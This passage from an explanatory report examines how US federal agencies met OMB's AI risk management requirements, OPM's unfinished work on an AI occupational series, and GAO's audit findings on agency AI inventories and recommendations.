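Agencies had mixed results in meeting the deadline for AI risk management. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had one of the fuller responses. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them.

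The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet requirements, and listed just one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

Some agencies instead reclassified AI tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since office software is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. But they make it hard to tell from the totals whether agencies' use of AI has become safer or has only been relabeled.

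The Departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had not posted updated inventories and did not respond to the reporters. DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, and FedScoop reported that it did not post its update until July. Its high-impact uses included Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by their faces.

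Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS still fell short of the administration's own minimal standards. OMB does not appear to have publicly penalized any agency for missing the deadline.

Waivers were rare. Agencies have little need for them when they can decide that a use is not high-impact. The Department of Energy reported one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

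A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 has since given the department's Chief AI Officer a broader power to waive any of its own AI rules, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that a rule with "its own off switch" is no rule at all. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the seven practices, but they do not protect rules that DHS made for itself.

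### How compliance plans work

Only the compliance plan in this system comes directly from the Act. Vought promised agencies a template and required them to explain in the plan how they would update their internal AI principles.

GSA posted its plan in September 2025, the month it was due. The obvious place to check whether GSA did what it planned is its AI inventory, which it published months after other agencies. According to FedScoop, that inventory did not sort GSA's uses by risk level. GSA said it had not had to stop using any AI for non-compliance, but outsiders could not tell from the inventory which uses it had counted as high-impact.

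### Did the Act keep the guidance alive?

Vought wrote in a footnote that the Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". The Biden order that had prompted the first version, M-24-10, had already been revoked, so the Act gave OMB a reason, independent of either president, to have a memorandum. Withdrawing M-24-10 without replacing it would have put OMB back in breach of section 104.

It is harder to show that the Act changed what happened, because President Trump might well have kept some form of guidance without it. He had ordered OMB to revise M-24-10 rather than withdraw it, and his own Executive Order 13960 had endorsed similar principles in 2020.

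The Act also does little to protect the memorandum's contents. It does not mention Chief AI Officers or require any of the seven practices, so a future director could delete them and leave only recommendations. The Act does require OMB to identify best practices on discrimination, but M-25-21 says little about them. Agencies must document data about protected groups and describe how they will reduce unlawful discrimination, but Vought dropped Young's instruction to compare how well the AI works for different groups. It is debatable whether the remaining text amounts to "best practices".

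OMB issued two related memoranda under different legal authorities. M-25-22, also from April 2025, covers AI purchasing and is based on Executive Order 14179 and section 7224(d) of the Advancing American AI Act. Section 7224(d), which expires on 23 December 2027, requires OMB to align AI contracts with its section 104 guidance. M-26-04, from December 2025, sets contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for large language models. It carries out Executive Order 14319, which a later president could revoke.

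### When the next update is due

Section 104(d) requires an update within two years of the memorandum and "every 2 years thereafter for 10 years". OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, so the first update was due by 28 March 2026. OMB issued that update, M-25-21, almost a year early. The Act does not make clear whether an early update changes the later deadlines. The next update is due by 28 March 2028 if the original dates still apply, or by 3 April 2027 if the two years run from the latest memorandum.

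M-25-21 requires agencies to file plans every two years "until 2036", which is slight evidence for the later date. Two years from March 2024, plus the ten years in the Act, comes to 2036, whereas restarting the count in April 2025 would give 2037. But M-24-10 has the same wording, and OMB may just have copied it.

Whether M-25-21 is an update or a new memorandum also affects the public's right to comment. Section 104(b) requires a public draft of the original memorandum but not of updates, and OMB does not appear to have published a draft of M-25-21. That is easy to defend if M-25-21 is an update, but harder if OMB regards it as a new memorandum that restarts the schedule.

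As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced M-25-21. OPM was still applying it in August, and Wilkinson compared DHS's new directive with it in October. Agencies must file their next plans by the end of September 2027 unless OMB issues new guidance before then.

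## What became of the duties on AI jobs, and what did the auditors find?

OPM decided in 2023 not to create an AI job series and does not appear to have created one since. It did identify, a year after the Act's deadline, the skills that AI jobs require. In December 2023, GAO published an audit of this work and of work by OMB, GSA and 23 large civilian agencies.

### What section 105 asked for

Section 105 gave OPM four tasks, all due by 27 June 2022:

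1. identify the key skills and competencies (the knowledge and abilities a job demands) for AI jobs;
2. establish an occupational series, or update and improve an existing one, to include jobs whose primary duties relate to AI;
3. estimate, "to the extent appropriate", how many employees each agency has in AI jobs;
4. use that estimate to forecast how many each agency will need in two and in five years.

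The second task matters most to the two that follow it. An agency can count its civil engineers by counting the jobs in series 0810. Applicants can search for vacancies under the same number, and OPM can use it to compare agencies. AI jobs have no such number, so someone who builds machine learning models for the government may be classified as a statistician, an economist or a computer scientist, alongside colleagues who do no AI work. To count these people, OPM has to ask every agency, and each agency has to decide who qualifies.

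### A late plan and a quick count

OPM's first deadline, for sending Congress a plan and timeline, was 26 April 2021. It delivered them in December 2021, more than seven months late. According to GAO, the plan had six phases and ran through fiscal year 2023, which began in October 2022. OPM therefore apparently planned to do some of the work after the June 2022 deadline.

On 6 July 2023 OPM completed the first task by issuing a list of general and technical competencies for AI work, which it had developed with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

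OPM had begun the count two weeks earlier. It asked 24 large agencies how many of their employees were doing AI work on 1 June 2023, and in which occupational series. All but one agency answered. OPM then estimated how many AI employees the agencies would need in fiscal years 2025 and 2028.

In a letter to GAO in November 2023, OPM called the forecast "extremely premature" because agencies had not yet settled which occupations were doing AI work, and it expected the numbers to change dramatically. The letter reported that AI work was spread over 84 occupations but did not give the number of people doing it. The Act does not require OPM to publish the totals or send them to Congress.

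In 2024 OPM added a survey, a competency model and guidance on hiring for AI work. It later issued guidance on classifying AI jobs.

### Should AI have its own series?

OPM bases its argument against a series on those 84 occupations. It told GAO that neither a single AI series nor several would suit agencies' different needs and missions. It proposed a guide to help agencies recognize AI work, classify the jobs that involve it and decide who is qualified for them.

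This is a good argument against moving everyone who works with AI into one series, because a meteorologist who builds forecasting models still needs to know meteorology. But the Act's series would include only jobs whose *primary* duties relate to AI, while OPM had asked agencies about all employees "performing AI work". The figure of 84 occupations therefore doesn't show how many occupations include jobs that are mainly about AI.

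OPM's argument also leaves out the Act's other option, which was to update an existing occupational series. OPM could, for example, have revised the computer science series, 1550, to describe AI jobs explicitly. The guide may help managers write job descriptions, but it doesn't give the government a series number for counting AI jobs.

GAO did not dispute where AI work takes place, but replied that the law requires a new or updated occupational series and that OPM had produced neither. It also warned that without OPM's help, agencies would struggle to define AI jobs, duplicate one another's work and follow inconsistent practices. GAO had the stronger legal argument. If OPM is right that a series is a bad idea, Congress has a reason to amend section 105, but OPM must follow all of it until Congress does.

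### OPM's work in 2025 and 2026

By May 2024 GAO had accepted that OPM had finished the estimate and the forecast, which left only the series. OPM now says it has dealt with that too. Its *Appendix*, a list of older audit recommendations for its fiscal year 2026 budget, states in the entry on AI jobs that "Corrective actions have been completed and are being reported to GAO". OPM does not explain what it did. It may have updated a series, or it may hope that GAO will accept the classification guidance instead.

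OPM does not appear to have announced a new estimate or forecast. Section 105 sets one deadline for them and does not require updates, so OPM can leave the 2023 figures as they are, though they are probably well out of date. A new count may be harder now because OPM cut staff in fiscal year 2025 in a unit that handles government-wide personnel data. OPM attributed delays in publishing federal payroll data to those cuts.

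OPM has been pressing agencies to hire more technical staff. It also wants at least 33% of the government's external hires to be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans*). Without an occupational series for AI, it will be hard to tell how many of the new recruits work mainly on AI.

OPM now has a convenient chance to fix this. In November 2026 it started the first cycle of a review that will eventually cover more than 600 job series, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026). The aim is to base each series on current skills. Updating just one series to include AI jobs would complete the last task in section 105.

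### How GAO ran its audit

GAO worked on its audit from April 2022 to December 2023. The audit covered 23 of the 24 largest agencies and left out the Defense Department, whose AI work GAO had recently examined in other reports. GAO selected 18 requirements from the Act, Executive Orders 13859 and 13960, and M-21-06, OMB's 2020 memorandum on regulating AI outside the government.

GAO rated a requirement as implemented if an agency gave evidence that it had met all of it, partially implemented if it had met some of it, and not implemented if there was no such evidence. These were the ratings for the three offices with duties under the Act:

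| Office | Requirement | Source | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Issue a memorandum on agencies' own use of AI | The Act | Not implemented |
| OMB | Issue a memorandum on regulating AI | Order 13859 | Implemented |
| OMB | Publish a roadmap of planned AI guidance | Order 13960 | Implemented |
| OPM | Send Congress a plan for its work on AI jobs | The Act | Implemented |
| OPM | Complete the four tasks on AI jobs | The Act | Partially implemented |
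| OPM | List federal programs that rotate staff between jobs | Order 13960 | Not implemented |
| OPM | Report on using those programs to spread AI expertise | Order 13960 | Not implemented |
| GSA | Create the AI CoE | The Act | Implemented |
| GSA | Recruit outside AI experts through a fellowship | Order 13960 | Implemented |

The scale measures whether a task was completed, not how well or how promptly. OPM got full marks for a plan that was seven months late, and GSA got full marks for a center it had set up before the Act passed. GAO confirmed that the center had held events, hosted working groups and published a newsletter, but it did not rate the center's seven statutory duties one by one. There is no public evidence that GSA carried out some of these duties, such as publishing information on other agencies' projects, and GAO's rating does not show that it did.

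GAO's finding that OMB had fallen short was soon out of date. OMB had already published a draft memorandum for comment when GAO released the audit, and issued the final version, M-24-10, less than four months later.

### What the agency ratings leave out

GAO found that ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement that applied to them and twelve had met some. The remaining agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was exempt from Executive Order 13960. These results are almost no guide to compliance with the Act, because GAO marked the only duty the Act gives to every agency as "pending". That duty is to publish either a plan for following OMB's memorandum or a statement that the agency has no use for AI, and OMB had not yet issued the memorandum.

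Some agencies had acted without OMB's guidance. NASA, for instance, published a framework for the ethical use of AI in April 2021. GAO expected that agencies without that guidance would develop inconsistent policies.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt from Executive Order 13960 as an independent regulatory agency, but not from the Act. It told GAO that it had no uses of AI. Once OMB issued its memorandum, the Act required the commission to say so in writing or publish a plan. The same requirement applied to the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, which also reported no uses.

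### The 1,241 uses of AI

Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current and planned AI uses for fiscal year 2022, the audit's best-known figure. The count comes from the AI use case inventories that Order 13960 required. NASA had 390 uses, the Department of Commerce 285 and the Department of Energy 117. About half of the uses were in science. Commerce, for example, counted seabirds and seals in drone photographs. The agencies made 888 uses public.

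Agencies reported that 228 AI uses were in operation and 516 were planned. For the other 497, they left the stage blank or gave an answer outside the official options. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, entered "FDA approved". The number in operation could therefore have been much higher than 228.

GAO found faults in 15 of the 20 inventories:

- Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as the stage of a project or a person to contact.
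- Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects that did not belong in the inventories, more than a fifth of all the uses.
- Four agencies listed some uses twice.
- Two agencies listed systems that they later decided were not AI. The State Department removed 15 of these.

The five agencies with complete inventories had an easier job because they reported only 19 uses in total. The figure of 1,241 uses is only a rough indication of how much AI the government was using, because some errors raised it, others lowered it, and it excludes the Defense Department.

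### Which recommendations concern the Act

Only two of GAO's 35 recommendations to 19 agencies concern the Act. The table sorts the recommendations by subject and shows how many GAO had closed as implemented by July 2025, according to its 2025 catalogue of federal AI requirements.

| Subject | Source | Recommendations | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI inventories | Order 13960 | 15 | 0 |
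| Plan to bring AI into line with the order or retire it | Order 13960 | 10 | 0 |
| Use job rotation programs to spread AI expertise (OPM) | Order 13960 | 2 | 2 |
| Publish a roadmap of AI guidance (OMB) | Order 13960 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarify or carry out duties on regulating AI | Order 13859 and M-21-06 | 5 | 1 |
| Issue guidance on agencies' AI (OMB) | The Act | 1 | 0 |
| Complete the work on AI jobs (OPM) | The Act | 1 | 0 |

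GSA was among the agencies that needed to correct their inventories. Like OPM, it had no plan to bring its AI into line with Order 13960. It told GAO that it was waiting for a new executive order and OMB's memorandum.

OMB accepted the recommendation to issue guidance but disputed the one about the roadmap. It argued that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed after GAO sent out its draft report, already listed OMB's planned guidance with deadlines. GAO agreed and closed the roadmap recommendation in July 2024. President Trump revoked the order six months later, so the roadmap behind one of the four successes is no longer in force.

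GAO left the other OMB recommendation open after M-24-10 came out. In May 2024, GAO found that OMB had met most of the requirement but had not given agencies the template for their plans. GAO's 2025 catalogue still listed a template among OMB's tasks, this time under M-25-21 and without a due date.

The audit made four recommendations to OPM. GAO closed the two on job rotation after OPM published an inventory of the programs, with advice on expanding them, in February 2024. OPM now describes the one on AI jobs as complete. The last asked OPM to plan how to bring its own AI into line with Order 13960. It was open in July 2024 but is missing from OPM's list for 2026, which may mean that GAO has closed it. If so, the total number of closed recommendations could have risen above four since July 2025.

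### GAO's later reports

GAO's 2025 catalogue covers 94 AI requirements, 15 of which apply to OMB. GAO included only those with ongoing or future deliverables, so an overdue task with a single deadline can be left out even if it is unfinished. That probably explains why OPM has no entry in the summary table, even though GAO had not yet closed its recommendation on AI jobs.

GAO's catalogue gives 3 April 2027 as the deadline for OMB's next update to its AI memorandum, with further updates every two years until April 2037. That is the earlier of two possible dates and reflects only GAO's interpretation. OMB officials declined to meet the auditors and did not respond to the draft.

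In April 2026 GAO examined how agencies buy AI, at the request of Senators Thom Tillis and Gary Peters, who had co-sponsored the 2019 Senate bill. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, although some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting.

The auditors examined 13 purchases at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. OMB wants agencies to share what they learn from such purchases through an online repository that GSA developed. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting those lessons, because their policies did not require it, so they risked repeating one another's mistakes on matters such as testing and data rights. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies. Part of this work resembles what section 103 had assigned to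 GSA's AI center until four months earlier.
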